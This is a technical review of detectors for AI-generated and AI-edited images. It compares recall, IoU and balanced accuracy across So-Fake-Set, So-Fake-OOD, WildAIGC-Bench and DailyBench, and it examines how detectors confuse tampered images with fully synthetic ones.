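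A single stray pixel turns "real" into "tampered". Suppose a network wrongly marks each pixel of an authentic photograph with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one stray mark among $N$ pixels is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With one error per million pixels, a 448 × 448 photograph has an 18% chance of being falsely labelled "tampered", and a 1024 × 1024 photograph has a 65% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so the same error rate would affect fewer photographs, but one wrong pixel is still enough to change the verdict. The rule also labels a fully synthetic image "tampered" if the mask misses a single pixel.

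Under this rule, recall on tampered images doesn't measure whether the mask is in the right place. A program that always marked the top left quarter of the picture would classify every tampered image correctly.

The program could tolerate stray pixels by treating a mask that covers less than 1% of the picture as empty and one that covers more than 99% as full. But a perfect mask of a 100 × 100 pixel edit covers just under 1% of a 1024 × 1024 picture, so the edited picture would count as real. A photograph with nearly everything replaced would count as synthetic. The best tolerance depends on how small the edits are and how many stray pixels the masks contain, and both vary between datasets.

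### Small specialists keep up on SID-Set

*ForensicsTok* gives the following recalls on SID-Set. Every detector had trained on the dataset.

| Detector | Type | Real | Synthetic | Tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSS-Net | Specialist | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| PSCC-Net | Specialist | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| TruFor | Specialist | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| SparseViT | Specialist | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
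| SIDA | Multimodal | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ForensicsTok | Multimodal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

MVSS-Net ties with ForensicsTok, and SparseViT is one point behind them. SparseViT's encoder has about 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while ForensicsTok has about 8.5 billion. SparseViT takes 0.04 seconds per image, and ForensicsTok takes 1.39 seconds.

SID-Set uses a different generator for each fake class, which may make the classes easy to separate, so the close scores don't show that the designs are equally good. The same networks differ much more on the six localization datasets, where average IoU is 0.48 for MVSS-Net, 0.64 for SparseViT and 0.68 for ForensicsTok. SIDA averages 0.44, well below SparseViT, so a large multimodal model isn't enough by itself.

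ForensicsTok is also more sensitive to compression than SIDA. At JPEG quality 70, its average F1 on those datasets fell from 0.79 to 0.66, while SIDA's fell from 0.57 to 0.54. ForensicsTok still scored higher, but its larger drop suggests that it depends more on fine traces.

Two results for PSCC-Net seem to conflict. A tampered recall of 0.01 means that its mask was completely empty or completely full for 99% of the edited photographs. Yet when Huang and colleagues trained PSCC-Net on SID-Set, its average IoU on tampered images was 35.7%. An empty mask has an IoU of zero, and a full mask's IoU equals the share of the picture that was edited, so such masks could average 35.7% only if the edits were very large. The two teams probably trained PSCC-Net differently or used different thresholds for marking a pixel as edited.

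TruFor did very well on both kinds of fake but got 27% of the real photographs wrong, as we would expect if stray marks were causing the errors. If most of the masks for those photographs contained only a few marked pixels, a small tolerance would correct many of the labels. Publishing the distribution of mask sizes for each class would show whether they did.

### Classification against segmentation

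A classifier can combine weak evidence from the whole picture without locating the exact boundary of an edit. A segmentation network has to label every pixel, but it learns from masks that mark the edited areas, and a user can check its output against the picture.

The
 way PSCC-Net produces its verdict can greatly affect its accuracy. The So-Fake team gave it a separate three-way classifier and trained it on their dataset. Its recall on tampered validation images was 78.2%, compared with 1% on SID-Set, where its labels came from masks. The datasets differ, so the output method can't account for the whole gap, but the network can evidently learn to separate the classes.

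A detector that outputs both a label and a mask does not need to derive the label from the mask. However, the two outputs can contradict each other, as when the label is "tampered" but the mask is empty. The designer then has to decide whether to trust the label, trust the mask or report the disagreement.

### The Padova detector: one backbone, two branches

Gallina and colleagues built a much smaller detector with both outputs. It uses DINOv2, a pretrained vision network whose weights stay frozen. DINOv2 divides a picture into 14-pixel patches, and each layer produces one vector per patch and a summary vector for the whole picture.

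The classification branch takes summary vectors from several layers, because earlier layers keep fine detail that later ones may lose. It learns how much weight to give each layer, adds the weighted vectors and passes the result to a small three-way classifier. Training combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart.

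The mask branch instead uses the patch vectors from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. It arranges them in a 37 × 37 grid that matches the picture's layout, merges the layers, and enlarges the grid into a mask. DINOv2 already computes these vectors when it runs for the classifier, so the mask adds little computation.

As in SIDA, the mask branch runs only after a "tampered" verdict. Gallina and colleagues trained it only on tampered images, so its training data included no examples where the correct mask is empty. When the classifier wrongly flags an authentic photograph as tampered, the branch will probably mark some part of it.

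### How much did DINOv2 help?

Gallina and colleagues compared DINOv2 with CLIP by training and testing both versions on SID-Set.

| Class | CLIP (%) | DINOv2 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.1 | 93.1 | −2.0 |
| Synthetic | 95.9 | 99.8 | +3.9 |
| Tampered | 69.0 | 93.3 | +24.3 |
| Average | 86.6 | 95.4 | +8.8 |

The average rose by 8.8 points, but the score on tampered images rose by 24.3 points while the score on real ones fell by 2. That drop matters where most pictures are authentic. In the earlier example of a feed with 98,000 real, 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 tampered images, switching to DINOv2 would find 243 more tampered images but cause 1,960 more false alarms.

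Gallina and colleagues attribute the improvement to DINOv2's patch features. They argue that CLIP misses small local differences because it was trained to describe whole images and concentrates its attention on a few patches.

Resolution may also explain much of the gain. DINOv2 received a 518 × 518 crop at its original scale. CLIP received a 512 × 512 crop shrunk to 224 × 224, which removes fine detail and leaves only 256 patches, compared with DINOv2's 1,369. An edit 64 pixels wide would shrink to 28 pixels, or two patches across. The complete DINOv2 setup works better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from DINOv2 itself. Running DINOv2 on the same shrunken crops would help separate the two effects.

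### The missing tampered column

To see whether the detector works on another dataset, Gallina and colleagues trained it on So-Fake-Set and tested it on SID-Set. They report a recall of 96.0% on real images and 99.7% on "fake" ones. They follow the format of an earlier So-Fake table and give no recall for tampered images, even though CLIP and DINOv2 differed most on that class.

Elsewhere, Gallina and colleagues use "Fake" for fully synthetic images. If the 99.7% covers only synthetic images, it isn't comparable with the older detectors' scores in the same column, which average synthetic and tampered images. For example, SIDA's entry is 95.0%, but its recall on SID-Set's synthetic images alone is 98.7%.

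The test is also easier than "cross-dataset" suggests, because the detector had trained on similar material. Its training set, So-Fake-Set, includes photographs from OpenImages and fakes from FLUX and Latent Diffusion, the main sources for SID-Set's three classes. This overlap may be why the detector recognised more of SID-Set's real photographs (96.0%) than the version trained on SID-Set itself (93.1%).

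Gallina and colleagues report a localization score for the same test, an IoU of 72.95% on the tampered images. They score masks regardless of the classifier's verdict, so the IoU doesn't show how many of those images the classifier would have labeled as tampered.

### Cropping and running cost

The detector processes only a 518 × 518 crop from the centre of a large picture, which covers 26% of a 1024 × 1024 image and about 2% of a 12-megapixel photograph. Gallina and colleagues' failure cases include edits that fall mostly outside the crop, leaving only a small part that is difficult for the network to recognise. In other cases, the mask spreads beyond a very small edit, or the network locates the edit roughly but with low confidence, so the mask is incomplete.

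Much of the cropping problem doesn't show up on So-Fake-Set, because at least half of its tampered training images are 512 pixels on their long side and fit entirely within the crop. The detector's validation IoU was 77.8%, far above So-Fake-R1's 48.6%. However, the examples show the true masks cropped along with the images, so the detector's score probably ignores any part of an edit outside the crop. If So-Fake-R1 was scored on whole images, the gap is partly due to the detector's easier test.

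The low running cost is a clearer advantage. Gallina and colleagues timed four models on the same graphics card, using 30 SID-Set images.

| Model | Parameters | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Padova detector | 96.9 million | 16.4 |
| SIDA-7B | 7.71 billion | 262.6 |
| LISA | 7.70 billion | 652.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.29 billion | 1,763.6 |

At these speeds, a million images would take the Padova detector about 4.6 hours and SIDA about 73 hours. The Padova detector could therefore process several crops per image and still finish sooner, which could reduce the cropping failures.

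### So-Fake-R1: two readers and a referee

The 2026 version of So-Fake-R1 separates what a picture shows from the forensic traces in it. The So-Fake team based all three of its models on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal model.

The visual observer looks for problems a person could describe, such as mismatched shadows or an object sharper than its surroundings. It writes a report, chooses one of the three labels and draws a box around any suspected edit. The forensic evidence provider uses internal features from a frozen copy of Qwen. A small trained network turns them into a label, a confidence level, a possible box and measurements of how strong and how concentrated the suspicious signal is.

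A set of fixed rules, called the evidence gate, then compares the two records:

- If the labels agree and at least one record has enough support, the gate accepts the label. A "tampered" label also needs a usable box.
- If one record says "real" and the other "fully synthetic", a third model, the decision maker, examines the image and both records and chooses between those two labels.
- In all other cases, including any disagreement involving "tampered", the decision maker can choose any of the three labels.

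The gate accepted 75.2% of So-Fake-OOD's images directly, sent 3.6% to the two-way choice and sent 21.2% to the full choice. If an image is tampered but the readers call it "real" and "fully synthetic", the two-way choice can't produce the correct label because it isn't one of the options.

The decision maker was first trained on 2,465 of these difficult cases with model answers. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 cases then rewarded it for giving a correct label, placing the box well and agreeing with the correct reader. Its output includes a box but no mask, so SAM2, a general segmentation model, outlines whatever is inside the box. This should work better for replaced objects than for edited patches of sky or wall, which have no clear outline.

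### Which reader is better at what

The team tested each reader alone and also removed parts of the full system. The table shows recall on So-Fake-Set's validation images.

| Version | Real (%) | Synthetic (%) | Tampered (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer alone | 95.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 82.5 |
| Provider alone | 84.0 | 62.0 | 91.5 | 79.2 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 95.5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 87.0 |
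| Full system | 98.0 | 76.5 | 99.0 | 91.2 |
| Without the observer's report | 91.0 | 65.2 | 95.5 | 83.9 |
| Without the provider's report | 96.2 | 77.1 | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Decision maker without the image | 93.1 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 84.8 |

The observer outperforms the provider by more than 11 points on both real and fully synthetic images, but the provider is 13 points better on tampered images. Recall falls most on synthetic images when the observer's report is removed, and most on tampered images when the provider's report is removed.

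A simple vote gets close to the better reader's score on every class, so most of the benefit of two readers doesn't require a third model. The decision maker raises the average by another 4.2 points and the score on tampered images by 7. It needs the image to do this, since its average is lower than the vote's when it has only the reports.

The full system is weakest on synthetic images. Its published F1 scores pass the consistency check for three equal classes, so they can be used to estimate its mistakes. They imply that it labelled about 150 of every 1,000 synthetic images "tampered" and about 80 "real". The "tampered" errors may occur because the system confuses the generator with the type of forgery, since the three models that made all of So-Fake-Set's tampered images also made some of its synthetic ones.

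The So-Fake team acknowledges that the two readers may also share blind spots because both depend on Qwen. In one published failure, both readers flagged a girl's dress in an authentic photograph, and the gate accepted their label without calling the decision maker. Their boxes had exactly the same coordinates, as they did in a published success showing a woman beside a vintage car. Two independent readers would rarely agree so precisely, so the gate may give their agreement too much weight.

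### Scores from different versions of So-Fake

Gallina and colleagues took most of their comparison scores from the 2025 version of the So-Fake study, in which So-Fake-R1 was a single Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning, a label and a box. The 2026 revision changed the data, the training and So-Fake-R1 itself. The table shows percent accuracy on So-Fake-Set's validation images.

| Detector | 2025 version | Gallina and colleagues' table | 2026 revision |
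|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 91.2 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| TruFor | Not tested | 87.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.3 |
| SIDA | 91.9 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| So-Fake-R1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 91.2 |

The Padova detector, with an accuracy of 92.4%, ranks just behind So-Fake-R1 in Gallina and colleagues' table. Against the 2026 scores, it would rank ahead of So-Fake-R1 but behind EFFORT, which scored 95.5%. Neither ranking is reliable, because a detector's score can change by several points between versions.

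Localization scores have the same problem. So-Fake-R1's IoU is 48.6% in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, but its F1 fell from 63.9% to 56.4%. SIDA's IoU also stayed at 44.1%, while its F1 fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. New masks would normally change both scores, so the team may have calculated F1 differently or carried over the old IoU figures.

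## Performance on unfamiliar generators and real social media images

In real use, a detector has to classify images from generators it wasn't trained on and photographs that a platform has already resized and compressed. So-Fake-OOD tests detectors under both conditions, using social media photographs and images from commercial generators, with three labels: authentic, fully synthetic and tampered.

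### Scores by class, in and out of distribution

For the 2026 revision of So-Fake, Huang and colleagues retrained 16 existing models on So-Fake-Set and ran one more, FakeShield, with its released weights. They tested all 17, plus So-Fake-R1, on the validation images and So-Fake-OOD. The table gives the percentage recalls for eight of these models.

| Detector | Real: validation | Real: OOD | Synthetic: validation | Synthetic: OOD | Tampered: validation | Tampered: OOD | Average: validation | Average: OOD |
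|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 93.1 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 67.8 | 90.7 | 14.7 | 89.4 | 54.2 |
| UnivFD | 81.5 | 37.2 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 26.1 | 82.4 | 48.6 |
| DDA | 96.6 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 95.0 | 25.2 | 92.3 | 59.2 |
| EFFORT | 99.2 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 28.3 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| TruFor | 98.9 | 96.0 | 63.5 | 10.6 | 82.1 | 6.5 | 81.5 | 37.7 |
| SIDA | 94.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 68.0 | 87.1 | 45.8 | 88.2 | 65.6 |
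| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.3 | 86.5 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 96.1 | 38.5 | 88.3 | 65.3 |
| So-Fake-R1 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 99.0 | 50.8 | 91.2 | 72.0 |

Most of the loss in accuracy is on tampered images. EFFORT, the best detector on the validation images, lost 4.5 points on real photographs, 14.3 on synthetic images and 70.9 on tampered ones. So-Fake-R1 lost 4.0, 5.3 and 48.2 points. It has the highest balanced accuracy on So-Fake-OOD, 72.0%, but labels only about half of the tampered images correctly.

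EFFORT and SIDA have almost the same average on So-Fake-OOD, but SIDA finds more of the tampered images (45.8% against EFFORT's 28.3%) and mislabels more of the real photographs (17% against about 5%).

SIDA's higher tampered recall is typical of the retrained multimodal models, which found between 37% and 51% of the tampered images. The seven detectors that only classify images found between 11% and 28%, even though they trained on all of So-Fake-Set and the multimodal models trained on a sample of 100,000 images. The extra training images evidently didn't prepare the classifiers for new editors. The multimodal models may have benefited from their broad earlier training, or they may have memorised fewer of So-Fake-Set's quirks because they trained on less of it.

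Used alone, both of So-Fake-R1's components had much lower recall on tampered images after the change. The visual observer's fell from 78.4% to 37.5%, and the forensic evidence provider's from 91.5% to 45.6%. The full system's recall barely varied by source platform. It was between 93.6% and 94.9% for real photographs on all five platforms, and between 49.6% and 51.2% for tampered images on the three platforms whose photographs the team edited.

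### What the detectors called the tampered images

When the best detectors on So-Fake-OOD miss a tampered image, they usually label it fully synthetic rather than real.

Huang and colleagues don't publish confusion matrices, but recall ($R$) and F1 ($F$) are enough to calculate part of each one. When the classes are equal in size, a detector uses a label $2R/F - 1$ times for every image in that class. EFFORT has a recall of 73.6% and an F1 of 66.1% on synthetic images, so it used the label "synthetic" about 1,227 times for every 1,000 synthetic images. Of those uses, 736 were correct and 491 were false alarms. The same calculation for the other labels gives the following counts per 1,000 images of each class.

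| Class | EFFORT: missed | EFFORT: false alarms | So-Fake-R1: missed | So-Fake-R1: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 53 | 368 | 60 | 241 |
| Synthetic | 264 | 491 | 288 | 373 |
| Tampered | 717 | 146 | 492 | 238 |
| Total | 1,034 | 1,005 | 840 | 852 |

Every image a detector misses in one class is a false alarm for another, so total misses should equal total false alarms. The totals differ by less than 3% for both detectors, possibly because of slightly unequal class sizes and rounding.

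EFFORT wrongly labelled 491 real or tampered images as fully synthetic. It mislabelled only 53 real photographs in total, so at least 438 of the 491 were tampered images, or about 44% of the tampered images tested. For So-Fake-R1, the same subtraction (373 − 60) gives at least 313, or about 31%.

The counts also set upper limits. Seven of the 18 models have totals that agree to within 3%, and the table shows how each labelled the tampered images. The ranges cover every way of dividing the errors that roughly fits the totals, so their ends could be off by a few points.

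| Detector | Labelled tampered (%) | Labelled synthetic (%) | Labelled real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreAware | 10.9 | 62–74 | 15–27 |
| CNNSpot | 14.7 | 35–50 | 35–50 |
| DDA | 25.2 | 28–37 | 38–47 |
| EFFORT | 28.3 | 44–49 | 23–28 |
| LISA | 43.1 | 23–37 | 20–34 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 43.4 | 27–37 | 20–30 |
| So-Fake-R1 | 50.8 | 31–37 | 12–18 |

FreAware, which classifies images by their frequency content, labelled most of the tampered images synthetic, while DDA more often labelled them real. So-Fake-R1 identified between 82% and 88% of them as fake, and its low score comes mostly from labelling them fully synthetic instead of tampered. On the validation images, it misclassified only 1% of the tampered images, so it labelled at most 1% of them synthetic.

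The method can't be used for TruFor or PSCC-Net, because their scores are impossible if each image gets one label and the classes are equal in size. TruFor's recall of 96.0% and F1 of 47.9% on real images, for example, imply that it applied the label "real" 3,008 times to 3,000 images, before counting any other label.

The recovered counts also conflict with So-Fake-R1's accuracy of 86% to 88% in the test where it separated synthetic from tampered images made by the same editor. In the recovered counts, it labelled as "tampered" only 58% to 62% of the tampered images that it recognised as fake. Even if it labelled all the editors' synthetic images correctly, its average over the two classes would be at most 81%. The within-editor test may have been easier, perhaps because it offered only two labels, or some of the F1 scores may be wrong. Until someone publishes the confusion matrix, the 86%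 to 88% accuracy is weak evidence that So-Fake-R1 can tell the two kinds of fake apart.

### Why an edited photograph might look fully synthetic

One hypothesis is that commercial editors redraw the whole frame. If they do, many of So-Fake-OOD's tampered images are fully regenerated, and "fully synthetic" is the correct label for them by the pixel test.

GPT-4o and Ideogram 3.0 made all of these images. So-Fake-R1 detected 51.6% of GPT-4o's and 48.9% of Ideogram's, and its overall recall of 50.8% implies that GPT-4o made about 70% of them. Kuturin and colleagues found that edits by a GPT model often changed much outside the requested mask, which supports the hypothesis. However, recall was similar for both editors, so for the hypothesis to hold, Ideogram would probably have to redraw the frame as well. Huang and colleagues describe the editing models as preserving the surrounding context,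 though a picture can look preserved even if every pixel has changed.

A second explanation is that, because only three models made So-Fake-Set's tampered images, a detector could learn to associate their traces with the label "tampered" and those of any other generator with "synthetic". It would then label a photograph with a GPT-4o patch as synthetic even if the rest of the photograph were intact.

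Researchers could test the two explanations by pasting each edited region back into its original photograph and running the detectors again. If redrawing is the cause, the detectors should label far fewer images "synthetic". If they are reacting to an unfamiliar generator inside the mask, the label should often stay the same.

### Larger edits and a misleadingly stable localization score

Smaller edits can't explain the drop, because the edits in So-Fake-OOD are generally larger. The median mask covers 6.9% of the image in So-Fake-Set and 22.2% in So-Fake-OOD. Edits covering less than 5% of the image make up 45.7% of the tampered training images but 15.3% of those in So-Fake-OOD, while the share covering more than 25% rises from 25.6% to 45.3%. Larger edits give a detector more generated pixels to find, but they may also make an image look more like a fully synthetic one, which would add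 to the confusion between the two fake classes.

So-Fake-R1's average IoU for localization was 48.6% on the validation images and 47.8% on So-Fake-OOD, a similarity that Huang and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. However, So-Fake-R1 outputs a box only when its final label is "tampered", which happened for 50.8% of the tampered images in So-Fake-OOD. If the remaining tampered images counted as zero, the masks it did produce would need an average IoU of 94% to reach 47.8%, compared with 49% on the validation images.

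That is implausible, so the score probably covers only the images that So-Fake-R1 labelled tampered. If so, the average over all tampered images would be about 24% (0.508 × 47.8%), roughly half the validation figure. The masks may be as good as they were in validation, but a user would get one about half as often.

### Training on one kind of fake

Huang and colleagues also tested how well training on one kind of fake transfers to the other. They trained UnivFD on tampered images alone, on fully synthetic images alone, and on a mixture. Each single-type version did better on the type it was trained on, and mixed training narrowed the gap. They conclude that the two types leave partly different traces and deserve separate labels. However, So-Fake-Set's two fake classes come from different mixes of generators, so the test can't separate the effect of forgery type from the effect of generator.

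The generators alone can make a large difference to detection performance. CNNSpot was trained on fakes from one generator at a time, and the AUROCs were then averaged by generator family.

| Training generators | Models | AUROC on So-Fake-Set | AUROC on So-Fake-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | 14 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Open-source diffusion models | 13 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Commercial models | 3 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

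All of So-Fake-OOD's fakes come from commercial models, so training on images from such models helps most. An AUROC of 0.39 is worse than guessing, so the GAN-trained detectors tended to give real photographs higher "fake" scores than they gave fakes.

The variety of generators in the training data seems to matter more than the number of images. UnivFD's accuracy on So-Fake-OOD was 34.9% after training on images from only StyleGAN3 and Latent Diffusion, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and 48.6% after training on images from all 30 generators. When CNNSpot was trained on subsets that kept the full range of generators, its accuracy rose from 38.3% with a tenth of the data to 49.4% with three tenths, but only to 54.2% with all of it.

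Detectors can also perform poorly on unfamiliar subject matter. A version of UnivFD trained only on faces had an AUROC of 0.960 on faces and 0.562 on everything else. Training on all 12 of So-Fake's subject categories lowered the AUROC on faces to 0.897 but raised it to a usable 0.848 on other images.

### Simulated reposting

So-Fake-OOD's photographs have been through a social platform once, but its fakes came straight from the generators. To imitate further sharing, Huang and colleagues put every image through four processing chains. The simplest resizes the image and saves it as a JPEG. The longest resizes it twice and compresses it three times, first as a JPEG, then as a WebP, then as a JPEG again. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

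| Detector | Original | Resize and JPEG | WebP, then JPEG | Repost on a padded canvas | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 48.6 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 39.8 |
| CNNSpot | 54.2 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| DDA | 59.2 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| EFFORT | 65.5 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 51.9 |
| So-Fake-R1 | 72.0 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |

So-Fake-R1 was the most robust, losing 6.1 points under the longest chain, or 16% of its margin over guessing. EFFORT lost 42% of its margin. UnivFD lost fewer points than EFFORT, but this was 58% of its already small margin. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether performance fell more on tampered images than on the other classes. A simulation also can't reproduce everything that happens to a picture online, such as being screenshotted with captions and buttons around the edges.

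### Forgeries that had already circulated

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects fakes that people had shared. Automated searches followed news reports, fact-checks and social posts, and human reviewers accepted an image as fake only if they had specific evidence of AI use, such as a creator's disclosure or the original photograph. The benchmark has 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Detectors only have to label each image real or fake.

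The team tested 24 models: ten visual detectors, six multimodal models specialised in forensics and eight general-purpose multimodal models. The visual detectors found between 15.5% and 37.7% of the fakes. Their balanced accuracy averaged 58.0%, compared with 60.4% for the forensic specialists and 73.1% for the general-purpose models. Every visual detector scored lower on this test than it had averaged on eight earlier benchmarks.

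Yu and colleagues trained two of the visual detectors, PE-336 and PE-518, on So-Fake-Set and two other collections. PE-518 averaged 95.0% on the earlier benchmarks, but its balanced accuracy on WildAIGC-Bench was 60.6%. It called only 1.7% of the photographs there fake, but it detected just 22.8% of the fakes.

The headline scores mix generated scenes with edited photographs, but the benchmark also has 20 edits linked to their originals. A model gets a pair right if it flags the edit and classifies the original as real. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, got eight pairs right, PE-336 got two and PE-518 got none. Flipping a coin for each image would get five pairs right on average, and eight or more about one time in ten, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. On 17 of the pairs, most of the models classified both images as real.

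One pair includes a shopfront photo that somebody submitted as evidence that they had cleared a fire hazard. The edit removed two parked vehicles, and none of the 24 models got the pair right.

Changing the threshold wouldn't have made the visual detectors reliable, because no threshold can classify both images in a pair correctly when the edit has a lower "fake" score than its original. PE-518 gave the edit a higher score in only nine of the 20 pairs, and no visual detector did so in more than 14.

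General-purpose models can use evidence beyond the pixels. Kimi-K3 called a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire fake partly because the sign hadn't burned in the January 2025 wildfires. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues compared detection on the post as people saw it with detection on the picture alone. Cropping to the picture raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5.0 points and lowered the general-purpose models' by 12.8. On the 12 posts where the crop removed both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, the general-purpose models' recall fell by 44.8 points. The 73.1% average uses the cropped pictures, so these models' lead doesn't depend on captions. However, some of them may have learned about particular fakes from published fact-checks.

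The collection has biases. Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 fakes, and the photographs come mainly from large news sites. The benchmark can't include edits that nobody has exposed, so the true rate of missed edits online could be higher.

### Recent generators and editors

*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a much larger comparison of generated and edited images, again with two labels. One subset has about 92,000 fully generated images from seven recent generators, and the other has about 48,000 photographs edited by six editing models. The team ran 16 published detectors with their released weights, along with its own detector, FPD.

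The abstract contrasts balanced accuracies of 91% to 96% on GenImage with scores of 43% to 67% on the edited images. The second range is plain accuracy, on a test with more edited images than real ones. LTD and PROBE, the detectors at either end of that range, have balanced accuracies of 53.3% and 70.8% on the same test, so the drop from GenImage is still large but smaller than the abstract suggests.

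Edited images were harder for only some detectors. DINO-Det's balanced accuracy was 76.5% on whole images and 58.2% on edited ones, and NPR's fell from 67.5% to 54.4%. PROBE scored about 71% on both, while B-Free did better on edited images (61.7%) than on whole ones (52.7%). The choice of editor often mattered more, as seen in the share of edited images that five detectors flagged as fake.

| Detector | FLUX-Fill, object masks (%) | FLUX.2-klein (%) | Step1X-Edit (%) | Qwen-Image-Edit (%) | Nano Banana 2 (%) | GPT-Image 2 (%) |
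|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 36.8 | 42.2 | 34.0 | 94.2 | 53.3 | 74.2 |
| DDA | 20.6 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 90.3 | 39.4 | 75.1 |
| OmniAID | 16.3 | 22.2 | 32.9 | 86.7 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| B-Free | 38.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 | 70.8 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| DINO-Det | 9.5 | 11.9 | 14.8 | 41.7 | 6.3 | 46.6 |

These detectors wrongly flagged between 2% and 15% of the real photographs. The last two columns are based on 383 and 438 edits, far fewer than the other columns.

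FLUX-Fill works from a mask, while the other five editors follow a written instruction. The high detection rates for Qwen-Image-Edit fit the idea that instruction-based editors redraw the whole frame and leave traces throughout it. But FLUX.2-klein and Step1X-Edit also work without a mask, and most of the detectors caught their edits only a little more often than FLUX-Fill's. Some of these editors may not redraw the whole frame, or they may do so without leaving traces that these detectors pick up. The detector ForgeLens flagged 87% of GPT-Image 2's edits but no more than 7% of any other model's, so GPT-Image 2's output probably has some distinctive feature.

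Larger masks didn't help detection much here either. Jiang and colleagues had FLUX-Fill replace boxes around objects, which covered 2% to 30% of the picture, or random rectangles, which covered 30%. PROBE flagged 36.8% of the object edits and 35.4% of the rectangle edits.

The team then retrained most of the detectors on real photographs and fully synthetic images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator. This greatly improved detection of fully synthetic images but had much less effect on detection of edited ones.

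| Detector | Whole images: before (%) | After (%) | Edited images: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 49.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| LTD | 56.0 | 92.8 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| DDA | 67.7 | 84.0 | 66.9 | 62.4 |
| DINO-Det | 76.5 | 92.6 | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| FPD | 79.8 | 96.0 | 63.4 | 63.2 |

The scores are balanced accuracies. Like So-Fake's transfer test, they show that training on fully synthetic images prepares detectors poorly for edited ones. They also show that an outdated training set explains much of the failure on new generators, but not the failure on edits.

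### A small check of one detector

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype social media feed that shows viewers how creators used AI. The feed includes a publicly available detector, which the study tested, without retraining, on 400 images from two datasets. OpenFake supplied 100 real and 100 generated images, and FragFake supplied 100 photographs and an edited version of each.

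On OpenFake, the detector found 73% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 3% of the real photographs, with an AUROC of 0.946. On FragFake, it found 35% of the edited images and wrongly flagged 6% of the real photographs, with an AUROC of 0.758. With 100 fakes in each group, the margin of error on each recall is about nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in recall. Differences in the datasets' sources and file formats, which LeeYouk points out, may account for part of it.

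### Setting two-way results beside So-Fake's

All three studies support So-Fake's finding that edited photographs can defeat detectors that do well elsewhere, but they differ on how the detectors label those photographs. In the two-way tests, detectors label every edit they miss as real. PROBE, one of the better detectors in DailyBench, labelled most of the edits from three of the six editors as real, and the detector that LeeYouk tested did the same for 65% of FragFake's edits. On So-Fake-OOD, So-Fake-R1 labelled at most about 18% of the tampered images as real.

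Part of the reason may be that So-Fake-R1 was trained on tampered images, unlike most of the detectors in DailyBench. Such training doesn't guarantee success, since PE-518 had it too and failed on every pair in WildAIGC-Bench. So-Fake-OOD's tampered images may also be unusually easy to recognise as fake, because the edits are large and the editors may have redrawn the surroundings.

Merging So-Fake's two fake labels makes the comparison fairer. Based on the recovered counts, this would raise balanced accuracy on So-Fake-OOD from 72% to about 91% for So-Fake-R1 and from 65.5% to about 88% for EFFORT. When Huang and colleagues tested So-Fake-R1 on outside collections with two labels, it averaged 82.2%, ranging from 68.9% to 96.4%.

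The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because DailyBench gives a detector full credit for flagging an edited photograph, whether it found the edited region or would have called the whole picture synthetic. But DailyBench keeps its generated and edited images in separate subsets, so researchers could run three-way detectors on both and publish the confusion matrices. That would show whether the confusion in So-Fake-OOD is specific to its two commercial editors.
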